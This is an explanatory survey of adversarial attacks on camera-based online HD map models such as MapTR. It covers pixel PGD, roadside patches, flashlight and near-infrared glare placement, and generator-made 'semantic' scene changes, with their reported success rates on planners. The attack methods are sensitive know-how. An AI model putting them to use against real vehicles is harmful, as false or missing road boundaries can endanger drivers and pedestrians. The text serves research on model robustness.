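# Semantic attacks on online HD map construction, and why pixel-level defences miss them

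## What is online map construction, and what could an attacker make it get wrong?

A high-definition (HD) map is a machine-readable road map that records the positions of lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings to within centimetres. It stores them as lines and polygons with coordinates rather than as a picture. An automated vehicle uses the map to plan its path and to predict where other traffic will go. In online HD map construction, the vehicle predicts this map from its own sensor data as it drives, covering a few tens of metres of road and repeating the prediction several times a second.

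Security researchers have recently begun to attack these predictions. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used flashlights and printed patches at the roadside in what they describe as the first attack on this kind of model. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) targeted a different weakness. Their method, MIRAGE, uses an image generator to search for ordinary-looking changes to a scene, such as a shadow or a wet road, that make the predicted map wrong without changing the road layout.

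### Why vehicles predict the map

The older way to make an HD map is to drive a survey vehicle down the road, reconstruct the surroundings with SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping, which estimates the vehicle's position and the shape of its surroundings together), and annotate the lines by hand. This is expensive, and the map goes out of date as soon as a road crew repaints a junction. An online map is predicted as the vehicle drives, so it stays current and covers roads nobody has surveyed.

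The online models discussed here predict three classes of map element: road boundaries (the edge of the drivable road), lane dividers (the lines between lanes) and pedestrian crossings. A complete HD map can also hold road topology and traffic rules.

Lane detection, the task behind lane-keeping assistants in fairly ordinary cars, is a simpler relative of online map construction. It typically takes one image from a forward-facing camera and returns the lane markings in it. Online map construction takes images from all around the car and returns markings, boundaries and crossings in a single top-down frame. Lou and colleagues argue that errors in online map construction matter more, because trajectory prediction and motion planning use the map directly. They add that some companies merge the maps from many cars into one shared map, so a wrong line could reach vehicles that never passed the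 spot.

The first online models were slow. *MapGCLR* (2026), a paper on training such models, traces their development from HDMapNet to VectorMapNet to MapTR. HDMapNet classified the cells of an overhead grid, then grouped them into lines using hand-written rules. VectorMapNet produced map elements one after another, while MapTR predicts every line in a single step. In a comparison by MapTR's developers, the camera versions of the three models ran at 0.8, 2.9 and 11.2 frames per second, respectively. The attack studies mainly target MapTR, so its design is worth explaining in some detail.

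### From six photographs to a list of lines

*MapTR* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes images from six cameras that together cover 360 degrees around the car. An image network (a ResNet-50 in the standard version) turns each image into a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that encode what lies at each place in the image. A second module then maps these features into bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down coordinate frame centred on the vehicle. The BEV area is 30 metres wide and 60 metres long, divided into a grid of 100 by 200 cells (20,000 in total), each 0.3 metres on a side.

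The third stage, the decoder, is the one that matters most for an attacker. It works with a fixed set of queries. A query is a learned vector that serves as an empty slot for one map element, and standard MapTR has 50 of them, whether the car is on an empty straight road or in the middle of a junction. Each slot holds 20 points. To get a separate vector for every point, the model adds a vector for the slot to a vector for the position within it:

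$$q_{ij} = q^{\text{ins}}_i + q^{\text{pt}}_j$$

where $i$ runs over the 50 slots and $j$ over the 20 points. The resulting 1,000 vectors pass through six decoder layers. In each layer they exchange information with one another and then draw on the BEV features near the places where their points currently lie.

What comes out, for every slot, is a score for each of the three classes and a list of 40 numbers, the x and y coordinates of 20 points in order. For a boundary or a divider the points join up into an open line, and for a crossing they close into a polygon. (The order caused some trouble. A divider between two opposing lanes has no natural beginning, so in training MapTR accepts its points in either direction, and those of a crossing in any of 40 equivalent orders. Without this allowance accuracy dropped by 5.9 points on the scale explained below.)

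There are nearly always more slots than elements. During training, a matching procedure pairs each real element with one slot and gives the remaining slots the target "no object", so in use most of the 50 slots should get low scores. Every slot still produces 20 points, and only the score separates a kerb from an unused slot, so the software that reads the output needs a cut-off. Wang and colleagues keep an element if its score passes 0.3, but other groups use different cut-offs.

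Suppose slot 17's 20 points lie along the right-hand kerb, from beside the car to 25 metres ahead. Its scores are 0.45 for road boundary, 0.06 for lane divider and 0.02 for crossing. The highest score is above the 0.3 threshold, so the kerb goes into the map as a road boundary. If a shadow along the gutter then lowers the boundary score to 0.25, the software discards the slot, even though its points may not have moved. Unless another slot covers the same kerb, the map will show open ground there, just as it would if there were no kerb.

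How much of a push does this take? The score is a sigmoid of the network's raw output $s$:

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0.45 corresponds to $s \approx -0.20$ and a score of 0.25 to $s \approx -1.10$, so the raw output in the example had to shift by about 0.9. A boundary that starts at 0.95 needs a shift of about 3.8 to fall below 0.3, so elements that the model already gives low scores are easier to delete.

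The threshold also makes a count of deleted elements a rather blunt measure, because the count includes a slot whose score drops from 0.31 to 0.29 but not one whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.35. Wang and colleagues report their attack results mainly as such counts.

### nuScenes and average precision

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, with images from six cameras and annotations twice a second. The standard split is 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing.

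Developers compare map models by average precision (AP). To compute it they first need a rule for when a predicted line counts as the real one, and they use the Chamfer distance: take each point on one line, measure the distance to the nearest point on the other, average, and do the same in the opposite direction. If the distance is below a limit, the prediction is a match. With predictions ranked by score, precision is the share of accepted predictions that match a real element, and recall is the share of real elements that some accepted prediction matches. AP summarises precision over the whole range of recall, as one accepts lower and lower scores. The final figure for a class averages three limits, in metres:

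$$AP = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(AP_{0.5} + AP_{1.0} + AP_{1.5}\right)$$

A predicted kerb that runs parallel to the real one, 0.7 metres away, would fail at the first limit and pass at the other two. The mAP is the mean over boundaries, dividers and crossings, on a scale from 0 to 100. MapTR reached 50.3 after 24 passes through the training data and 58.7 after 110.

AP depends on the ranking of the scores, not on any threshold. In principle, an attack could lower every score in the dataset by the same proportion and leave AP unchanged, but still empty the map that a vehicle uses because every score would fall below the 0.3 threshold. Losses in AP and losses in detection counts are therefore not interchangeable.

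*MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) puts the geographic overlap between the benchmark's original training and validation sets at 79.4%. Road boundaries do not move between visits, so a model can do well on streets it remembers from training. A retrained MapTR scores 19.0 on a stricter split with 0.9% overlap, compared with 50.3 on the original. Some of that gap may have other causes, but a good part of the higher score probably comes from memory of particular streets. Wang and colleagues drew their test scenes from the nuScenes validation set and link to the publicly available MapTR weights. If those weights come from the original split, the attacks were tested largely on streets the model had seen in training. It is unclear how this affected the results, though familiar kerbs presumably get higher confidence scores, which would make them harder to delete.

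### Two ways to corrupt the map

A wrong map becomes dangerous when the planner, the module that chooses a path, uses it. Planners differ in how strictly they treat boundaries. Wang and colleagues describe a boundary across the lane as an impassable barrier, but in the path-search planner they run, crossing it only adds a large penalty (200 per grid cell, against 1 for free road). In either case, the planner relies on the lines in the map and has no second source that would reveal a missing line.

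The two attack goals in the MIRAGE study follow from this.

*Boundary removal* makes the model stop detecting map elements that exist. The term covers lane dividers as well as road boundaries. If the edge of the road is missing from the map, the planner penalises a path across the verge no more than any other, and the car may leave the road. If a divider is missing, the path may lead into oncoming traffic.

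*Boundary injection* makes the model output a road boundary that does not exist, placed where the attacker chooses, for example straight across the lane six metres ahead. The likely errors are an emergency stop on a clear road, with traffic close behind, or a swerve to avoid the false boundary.

Removal only requires lowering the scores of occupied slots, which almost any disturbance of the image might do to some extent. Injection is probably harder, because it requires raising an idle slot's score above the threshold and also arranging its 20 points into the shape of a boundary in the right place.

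An attack can also leave a boundary in the map but put it in the wrong position. Lou and colleagues aimed for this when they made models draw a fork as a straight road.

How an attacker finds a suitable change to the scene depends on what they know about the model. With *white-box* access, they have its weights and can compute gradients, which they use to work out how to adjust any quantity that goes into the image so that a given score falls. With *black-box* access, they have neither. They may be able to feed in images and look at the results, or they may have to attack without any feedback from the model. Lou and colleagues did both kinds of attack, using gradients to design the pattern on their patches and trial-and-error search to position their flashlights.

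MIRAGE needs white-box access to the map model, but Wang and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and never query it while they optimise an attack. They consider white-box access to the map model realistic because production models increasingly build on published architectures and weights, and because a manufacturer testing its own system has full access anyway. The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker because a company that trains a public model further on its own data ends up with weights that outsiders don't have. An outside attacker's success therefore depends a good deal on whether an image that fools the public model also fools the private one.

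### Newer models, and cars on the road

MapTR dates from 2022 and is now well behind the best models. On the original nuScenes split, *MapTCL* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 61.5 for MapTR's successor, MapTRv2, and 67.9 for MapTracker, which follows map elements from frame to frame. Both were trained for 24 passes through the data, as MapTR was when it scored 50.3. *MapTCL* adds a training penalty for maps that disagree between consecutive frames, which raises MapTracker's score to 70.2.

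Results on the stricter split are less encouraging. Zheng and colleagues retrained six published models on it, each with its official code, and compared them with their own model, MapLightning. The table shows a selection of the results and lists the road boundary score separately because the attacks mostly target boundaries.

| Model | Year | Road-boundary AP | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 2022 | 26.7 | 19.0 |
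| MapTracker | 2024 | 31.1 | 27.5 |
| MapTRv2 | 2025 | 32.6 | 26.7 |
| DAMap | 2025 | 35.9 | 25.5 |
| AugMapNet | 2026 | 29.9 | 27.5 |
| MapLightning | 2026 | 36.7 | 35.3 |

MapLightning's lead overall is large, but it comes mostly from pedestrian crossings. On road boundaries it is 0.8 points ahead of DAMap. (These are the developers' own measurements, in a preprint from October 2026. Kim and colleagues report 41.0 for their best model on yet another split with little overlap, and the two figures do not compare.)

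The designs have changed as well. MapLightning replaces the 20,000-cell BEV grid with 1,200 learned vectors and does not use the cameras' positions and angles, though it still produces a top-down map. *Driver2Map* (Yin, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary navigation map and a satellite image to the camera pictures, and neither of those changes when somebody alters the look of the road surface. Higher accuracy on clean images does not establish that the newer models are harder to fool. Wang and colleagues tested MIRAGE only on MapTR and left other map models to future work.

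The attack literature offers little firm evidence that vehicles on sale use online map construction. *MapNeXt* (2024), another paper on training map models, notes a trend among companies to "trade perception for HD map", meaning to replace the stored map with live prediction. Lou and colleagues make the stronger claim that leading companies have widely adopted online map construction, and they name Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto, along with the map suppliers TomTom and Baidu Maps. However, the claim is a single sentence in a background section, and its reference for Li Auto is the VectorMapNet research paper, which is not evidence about a car on sale. The same section credits the MapTR series to Li Auto, whereas the title page of Liao and colleagues' paper lists Horizon Robotics. Companies clearly work on the technique, and some of their staff helped to invent it, but these papers do not establish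 whether MapTR or a close descendant steers any production vehicle.

Wang and colleagues cite one experiment on a production car, a 2019 study in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab misled Tesla's Autopilot with irregular lane markings. They call the Tesla component an HD mapping model in their introduction, but a few pages later they call it lane detection.

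## How do pixel noise, roadside patches and light sources mislead a map model?

According to Wang and colleagues, people chose the misleading lane markings in the Tesla experiment by rule of thumb. The attacks in this section instead use an optimiser, a program that searches for the change with the largest effect on the map. Depending on the attack, the optimiser can alter every pixel of the camera images, the pattern on a board beside the road, or the position of a lamp.

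### Small steps on every pixel

A neural network's error depends on its weights and on the image it receives. Training changes the weights so that the error falls. An attacker with white-box access can leave the weights alone and change the image so that the error rises. The standard way to do this is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update

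$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $L$ is the error for weights $\theta$ and correct answer $y$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the error grows as one pixel value increases, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. If a step goes outside this set, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed one.

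Usually $S$ lets every pixel value move by at most $\varepsilon$ from where it started (an $L_\infty$ limit), so the projection just clips each value to that range. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, a value that starts at 0.52 can rise to at most 0.62. If earlier steps have brought it to 0.61 and the gradient still points upwards, the next step gives 0.63, and the projection cuts that back to 0.62.

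Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to trust this simple procedure as a yardstick. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final errors for each image were close together. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find images that cause much larger errors. Their networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, so the conjecture may not hold for a model with 50 slots and six cameras.

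For a map model, $L$ can be any quantity computed from the output, such as one that grows as the scores of occupied slots fall. Wang and colleagues run PGD on six images of 424 by 800 pixels with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With three colour channels, PGD can adjust about 6.1 million values. If the values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, each can change by up to about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, which is visible.

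The speckled look follows from the update. For small changes $\delta_i$ to the pixel values, with $g_i$ for their gradients, the error grows by roughly

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

and the attack reaches the upper limit when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient. A patch of sky with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as the kerb does. Nothing ties a pixel to its neighbour either, so one may brighten while the next darkens, or red may rise where blue falls. The individual contributions can be minute. In the earlier example, the raw score of a kerb had to drop by about 0.9 for the kerb to vanish from the map. Spread over 6.1 million values, that takes an average gradient of about 1.5 millionths per value, if the linear estimate holds that far.

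Wang and colleagues treat fine detail, or high spatial frequency, as a general mark of pixel and patch attacks, but other studies give reason for some caution. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), call the idea that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise a "common misconception". They find that the frequencies depend on the dataset and differ greatly between models trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) and on sets derived from ImageNet (larger ones). *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the model's frequency bias as a second influence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, perturbations still did considerable damage after a filter removed either their coarse or their fine part.

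Part of the evidence for MapTR comes from two vision-language models, which Wang and colleagues asked whether the attacked images looked real. The answers included the phrases "high-frequency patterned noise" and "speckled patterns". This description is probably right for these images, but it rests on the models' wording rather than a measured spectrum, which matters for defences that work by removing fine detail.

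Pixel PGD has no counterpart on the road because the attacker must alter the images between the camera and the model. Someone with that much control over a car's computer would have little need for it. These studies use it as an upper bound on what a white-box attacker could do. An attacker who can only change the surroundings can alter far fewer pixels, and has to alter them where the model is already weak.

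### A bias towards symmetrical roads

Lou and colleagues found such a weak point. They call a scene symmetric if the left and right road boundaries have similar or mirrored shapes, as on a straight road or at a regular crossroads. In an asymmetric scene, such as a fork or a merge, one boundary bends away while the other stays fairly straight.

To sort nuScenes frames into the two groups, they computed the curvature along both boundaries and flagged frames where the two curvatures differed by more than 0.3 and one side stayed nearly straight. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, then checked the map and camera images and removed false alarms, such as crossroads with ragged edges. The procedure also marks the *asymmetry anchor*, where the bending boundary starts to deviate.

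Without any attack, MapTR mapped 31 of 100 asymmetric scenes as symmetric, and VectorMapNet did so for 60. The MapTR figure is from the paper's table; the paper's text gives 35, but the table's row adds up to 100 only with 31.

MapTR also made the opposite mistake in 19 of 100 symmetric scenes, so by this measure its preference for symmetry is modest. The gap of 12 between the two groups of 100 scenes is only about two standard errors. VectorMapNet made the opposite mistake in 7 scenes, and its bias toward symmetry is clear.

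An experiment in the paper's appendix gives better evidence for MapTR. It used a roadside flashlight or patch to try to flip each scene's type. Pushing asymmetric scenes towards symmetry lowered boundary AP by 8.1 points with the flashlight and 9.7 with the patch, while pushing symmetric scenes towards asymmetry lowered it by only 1.2 and 1.3. An attack that aimed only to make the boundaries wrong lowered AP on symmetric roads by 8.4 points with the flashlight and 5.9 with the patch, so these roads are not immune to interference in general. It is apparently much easier to make MapTR straighten a bend than predict one that isn't there.

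Lou and colleagues offer three explanations. First, few of the training frames are asymmetric, only 2,471 of the 10,305 usable ones (24%). Second, the decoder's slots exchange information before their coordinates are final, so when glare hides the start of a turning, the decoder can still copy the shape of the straight boundary opposite. Third, each element consists of 20 points that can move freely, so the output format does little to prevent a curve from becoming a straight line.

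They also reran MapTR with random parts of the network switched off and used the variation in its predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty was 0.178 where the model had wrongly produced a symmetric road and 0.464 where it produced an asymmetric one. A system that flags uncertain predictions would therefore tend to miss these errors. They directly tested only the first of the three explanations, by training further on asymmetric frames, which helped in part.

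### Two goals, a patch and a flashlight

One of Lou and colleagues' two goals is *road straightening*, which makes the turn disappear from the map. To build the false boundary, they keep the real one up to the bend, then continue with a copy of the opposite boundary, shifted by the average road width. The optimiser minimises the Chamfer distance between the model's prediction and this false boundary.

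The *early turn* goal pushes the bending boundary outwards, away from the road. For each point $v_i$ on the real boundary, let $d_i$ be the direction from the lane's centreline to that point, of length 1. With $v'_i$ for the predicted point, the outward shift and the loss are

$$\Delta_i = (v'_i - v_i)\cdot d_i, \qquad L_i = -\lambda_{\text{out}}\max(0,\Delta_i) + \lambda_{\text{in}}\max(0,-\Delta_i)$$

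where $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ weight the reward for an outward shift and the penalty for an inward one. Suppose a kerb lies 4 metres from the centreline and the model draws it at 5.5 metres. Then $\Delta_i$ is 1.5, and the map shows a metre and a half of road where there is pavement. At a turning, the gap seems to open sooner than it does, and a planner that trusts the map cuts the corner.

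To optimise a patch, the program needs to know how a flat board beside the road would appear in each of the six images. It first converts every pixel of the pattern to a position in the world, using the board's centre, size and angle. It then projects that position into each camera. For a point at $(X, Y, Z)$ relative to the camera, with $Z$ the distance along the viewing direction, the image coordinates are

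$$u = f_x\frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f_y\frac{Y}{Z} + c_y$$

where $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image. Because of the division by $Z$, a board at twice the distance covers a quarter of the area. The program pastes the projected pattern $\rho$ over the original image $I$ with a mask $M$ that is 1 on the board and 0 elsewhere:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + \rho \odot M$$

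All these steps are differentiable, so the gradient of the loss runs from the predicted map through the projection to the printed pattern, and PGD can adjust the pattern. The constraint is the reverse of the one on pixel noise. The patch covers a small area, but inside it the colours may take any value, however garish. (Wang and colleagues rebuilt this attack as a baseline for their own and call it AdvPatch.)

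The flashlight works by glare. The program projects the lamp's position into each image and draws a blurred bright spot there, with an intensity that falls with the square of the distance. This rendering gives no usable gradient, so the search tries different positions and keeps the one with the lowest loss. For both the flashlight and the patch, a quick geometric score first shortlists positions close to the cameras and nearly in line with the asymmetry anchor. Each attack may query the model up to 400 times per scene. For the patch, that limit includes the PGD steps at each position tried.

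### Effects on the map and the route

For the main test, Lou and colleagues drew 100 asymmetric frames from the nuScenes validation set and gave MapTR's maps to a path-search planner. The unreachable goal rate is the share of frames in which the planner finds no route to at least one goal. The unsafe trajectory rate is the share in which a planned path crosses a real road boundary. The table's last column shows results from an equally long search over randomly sampled positions that did not use the symmetry bias.

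| Condition | Boundary AP | mAP | Planning failures | With random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unreachable goals* | | | | |
| No attack | 48.9 | 47.1 | 27% | |
| Road straightening, flashlight | 39.9 | 40.2 | 44% | 34% |
| Road straightening, patch | 39.0 | 41.9 | 44% | 33% |
| *Unsafe trajectories* | | | | |
| No attack | 48.9 | 47.1 | 10% | |
| Early turn, flashlight | 46.2 | 44.4 | 27% | 22% |
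| Early turn, patch | 44.2 | 44.5 | 21% | 11% |

With 100 frames, each percentage point is one frame. In 27 frames, the planner failed to reach at least one goal even without an attack, which suggests that MapTR performs poorly at forks. Road straightening caused this failure in another 17 frames.

The last column shows how much the symmetry bias contributes. A flashlight at the best of several random positions raised the number of frames with unsafe trajectories from 10 to 22, so 12 of the 17 extra failures needed no special insight into the model. Glare in the cameras is therefore harmful on its own. With the patch, random positions added one failure and the full method added eleven, a proportionally much larger difference. The patch result is less stable, however, since a later table in the same paper lists 17% instead of 21% for the early-turn patch on MapTR.

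The early-turn figures also illustrate how poorly AP measures danger. Lou and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, a general-purpose search method, as another baseline. With the flashlight, it lowered boundary AP to 45.9, slightly further than their own method did, but produced fewer unsafe trajectories (21 versus 27). A small shift of one boundary in the wrong place affects a planner's trajectory more than moderate errors everywhere.

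More accurate models were vulnerable too. Lou and colleagues repeated the attacks on two newer designs, MapQR and GeMap. With the flashlight, unreachable goals rose from 17% to 30% for MapQR, and with the patch they rose from 19% to 39% for GeMap. (GeMap did better, though still badly, with laser range data added to the camera images.)

Those attacks were computed with access to the model they targeted. Attacks computed on MapTR were then tested on VectorMapNet to see whether they would carry over to an unfamiliar model. Road straightening raised the share of unreachable goals from 58% to 66% with the flashlight and 73% with the patch. The early-turn attack didn't increase unsafe trajectories, which made up 25% before the attack, 25% with the flashlight and 24% with the patch. Road straightening seems to exploit something the two models share, while the early-turn attack depends on details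 that differ between them.

The largest effects were on VAD, a driving model that uses a single network to draw a map and plan a path from camera images. Its mAP fell from 50.8 to between 19.4 and 25.3, and the average error of its planned path over three seconds grew from 0.77 metres to between 3.69 and 3.71 metres. All four combinations of goal and tool fell within that narrow range of path error, which is odd because they were supposed to distort the map in different ways. This looks more like a general breakdown of the network than a path steered by a particular false boundary.

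Lou and colleagues then took a test vehicle with six cameras to eight asymmetric scenes on closed roads. They recorded images from the same spot with and without the attack and ran MapTR on them.

| Goal | No attack | Flashlight | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road straightening | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Early turn | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The model mapped one scene as straight even without an attack, so the flashlight's perfect score includes only seven changed maps. One of the flashlight's early-turn successes was a map in which the boundary was missing. The trials test individual frames, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades once the car has passed the lamp or the board. In a few further trials at night, only road straightening with the flashlight still worked, since a printed pattern needs light.

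In one of their trials in traffic, a passing vehicle happened to hide the asymmetry anchor briefly, and that alone was enough for MapTR to draw a straight road. The error depends on evidence being missing at the right place, which can happen without an attacker.

### Two lights instead of one

The straightening attack still failed in more than half of the 100 frames. In August 2026, several of the same researchers offered an explanation in *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). They noticed that in failed attacks, the glare covered one boundary of the turn but left another visible, and the model could restore the turn from that boundary's shape. They call this *cross-boundary compensation*. The mechanism behind the symmetry bias here works against the attacker, because the model can copy a curved edge from across the road as well as a straight one.

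On a road with a turning on the right, the left edge runs straight on, the near edge of the turning curves away to the right, and the far edge curves the same way a little further on. In a road-straightening attack, the near edge is the *target boundary*, which the attacker wants to change. The far edge is the *compensation boundary*, because its curve reveals the turning. The straight left edge is the *guiding boundary*, which the attack must leave visible because it supports the false prediction. In an early-turn attack, the left edge becomes the compensation boundary because it anchors the turn at its true position, and the far edge becomes the guiding boundary because it draws the turn outwards.

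TwinIR uses a black-box search to place its lights. It first searches along the target boundary for the light that lowers the loss most. It then keeps that light fixed, searches the compensation boundary for a second one, and accepts it only if the loss falls further. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 frames as the earlier study and added two models, MGMap and DAMap.

| Model | Unreachable goals: none / one / two lights | Unsafe trajectories: none / one / two lights |
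|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 27 / 44 / 55% | 10 / 27 / 30% |
| MGMap | 26 / 40 / 51% | 13 / 26 / 32% |
| DAMap | 26 / 41 / 53% | 14 / 25 / 33% |

For road straightening, the second light adds 11 or 12 frames on every model. For the early turn it adds 3 to 8, and the increase of 3 for MapTR could easily be due to chance. The second light also increases the loss in mAP. Under road straightening, the three models lose 6.5 to 7.0 points with one light and 8.2 to 9.0 with two.

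Hu and colleagues also tried up to five lights, and the results bear on how much of this is due to compensation. Under road straightening, the second light lowered mAP by a further 1.2 to 2.2 points, while the third, fourth and fifth together lowered it by only 0.6 to 0.7. This is consistent with the model getting most of its evidence for the turn from two boundaries.

However, the comparison with a single light isn't quite even. According to the main text, all methods have the same query budget, but in the supplement the single light gets up to 400 candidate positions and the second light gets up to 400 more. The acceptance rule also ensures that adding the second light never makes the loss worse. A sharper test would use the same number of queries but put the second light away from the compensation boundary, for instance next to the first. Hu and colleagues don't report such a test, so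 part of the gain may come from more glare and more searching.

The lights in TwinIR are near-infrared. Human eyes barely respond to wavelengths beyond about 700 nanometres, but silicon camera sensors respond up to about 1,100, and an infrared source can appear in their images as a white spot with a purple halo. Using infrared makes the lights hard for people to notice but doesn't affect the figures in the table, which come from nuScenes images with such spots added by computer. The figures would hold for any two lights that look the same to the camera.

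A production car's cameras might not record the infrared lights. Colour cameras commonly have an infrared-cut filter, because infrared light spoils the colours, and such a filter would weaken or remove the spots. Hu and colleagues tested the attack on a vehicle in a closed field, and they note in their supplement that its cameras had no such filter. They show one example of a straightened road and one of an early turn, but give no success rate. Their evidence that the light is inconspicuous is a photograph from an ordinary smartphone, which shows little change. The phone presumably had a filter, but it was photographing the vehicle and the beam was not aimed at it.

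## What makes an attack semantic rather than pixel-level?

Every attack in this field comes with a rule about which images the attacker may use, and the optimiser looks for the most damaging image that the rule allows. This rule separates a pixel attack from a semantic one. Let $x$ be the original camera images and $x'$ the attacked ones, $m(x)$ the correct map of the scene in $x$, and $R$ the set of all images that cameras at the same spot could really record. The allowed sets are then

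$$A_{\text{pixel}} = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every value } i\}$$

$$A_{\text{patch}} = \{x' : x'_i = x_i \text{ for every value } i \text{ outside the patch}\}$$

$$A_{\text{semantic}} = \{x' \in R : m(x') = m(x)\}$$

Pixel PGD searches $A_{\text{pixel}}$ and AdvPatch searches $A_{\text{patch}}$. A semantic attack should search $A_{\text{semantic}}$, which contains any image that could be a real view of the same road.

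A program can check the pixel and patch rules by subtracting one image from the other. Nobody has a formula for $R$ or $m$, so a semantic attack searches a substitute set of images, such as all colour shifts of a photograph or everything an image generator can produce. The attack's value depends largely on how well this set matches the one that $R$ and $m$ define.

$A_{\text{pixel}}$ and $A_{\text{semantic}}$ overlap. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a faint shadow that darkens the road by 0.05 belongs to both. PGD could produce that shadow, but speckle usually does more damage within the same limit.

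### Numerical distance and plausibility

Suppose a building casts a shadow on the road that covers 15% of the image and lowers the pixel values there from 0.5 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. This change of 0.2 is twice the limit that Wang and colleagues set for pixel PGD, so PGD could not produce the shadow within that limit.

A common measure of the overall difference between two images is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. For values between 0 and 1 it is

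$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean of the squared changes over all values. A higher PSNR means that the images are more alike. For the shadow, the MSE is $0.15 \times 0.2^2 = 0.006$, and the PSNR is about 22 dB. Noise that moves every value by 0.1 has an MSE of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 dB. By this measure the shadow is the smaller change, although it breaks the PGD limit and the noise keeps to it.

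The table adds two more made-up cases. One is a patch of the size Wang and colleagues use for AdvPatch, 60 by 120 pixels in a 424 by 800 image. The other is a cloud that dims a uniformly grey scene.

| Change | Largest change to a value | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud: every value from 0.5 to 0.35 | 0.15 | 16.5 dB |
| Noise: every value up or down by 0.1 | 0.1 | 20.0 dB |
| Shadow: 15% of values from 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 22.2 dB |
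| Patch: 2% of values up or down by 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.8 dB |

Most people would call the cloud and the shadow plausible and the other two fake, but no cut-off in either column of numbers separates the two pairs.

Wang and colleagues report PSNR for their own images, and the figures show the same problem. Their boundary-removal images have a PSNR of 30.5 dB when the search is free to change anything in the scene. When they steer it towards "a road with shadows", the PSNR falls to 26.6 dB. The steering is there to make the change more realistic, and it moves the images further from the originals. (With a very small search budget, the PSNR reaches 40.8 dB. That is suspiciously high for pictures from an image generator, since encoding and decoding a photograph usually costs more than that. The comparison may be with the generator's own version of the scene, in which case the figures understate the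 total change.)

### The correct map must stay the same

The limit on pixel changes also lets researchers reuse the dataset's annotations, because if no pixel value has changed by more than 0.1, the kerb in the image is almost certainly where it was. Without the limit, the annotations may no longer match the image. For example, an image generator prompted for a wet road might leave out the right-hand kerb. If MapTR then detects no kerb, its output is correct and the attack has failed, but counting missing detections would score it as a success.

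Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made this burden explicit. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier labels differently from a person:

$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ is the label a person would give, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label. Earlier work could assume that a small perturbation did not change the true label. Song and colleagues generated their images from scratch, so they paid five workers to label each one and took the majority vote. Workers could also mark an image as showing nothing legitimate.

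One of their targets was a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could make it misread at most 5.8% of the digits. Song and colleagues report a success rate of 88.8% against it. Every image in that test fooled the classifier by construction, so the figure is the share of images that the workers still read as the intended digit. For images meant as a 1, it was only 57.3%.

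Map construction makes the check harder. A worker can read a digit at a glance, but the correct map of a road consists of many lines with coordinates. An error of half a metre matters at the strictest AP threshold, and few people could tell from six pictures whether a generated kerb has moved that far.

Boundary injection is especially difficult for the attacker. The surest way to make a model report a kerb across the lane is to draw one in the image, but if the kerb is convincing, the correct map for that image includes it and the model has made no error. The attacker therefore needs marks that the model mistakes for a boundary but a person does not.

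A physical attack has an advantage here because the picture shows a real road. To a good approximation, a camera records the light falling on a surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. A shadow reduces only the light. In the example above, it multiplies every value by 0.6, so a white line at 0.9 drops to 0.54 and still stands out against asphalt at 0.3. The shadow doesn't move the paint or the kerb, whatever the model predicts.

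A generated image is not a photograph of a real road, so there is no physical road to check it against to see whether the layout has changed. Wang and colleagues give their generator the true road layout as an input and limit how far the search can move from the original scene. Both measures make a changed layout less likely, but neither checks the layout in the finished image.

### From colour shifts to image generators

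The term goes back to Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. They looked for an image $x^*$ that meets two conditions,

$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x), \qquad F(x^*) \neq F(x)$$

where $\Omega$ stands for human vision and $F$ for the model. People recognise objects by shape more than by colour. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another, left the brightness alone, and tried up to 1,000 such pairs per image.

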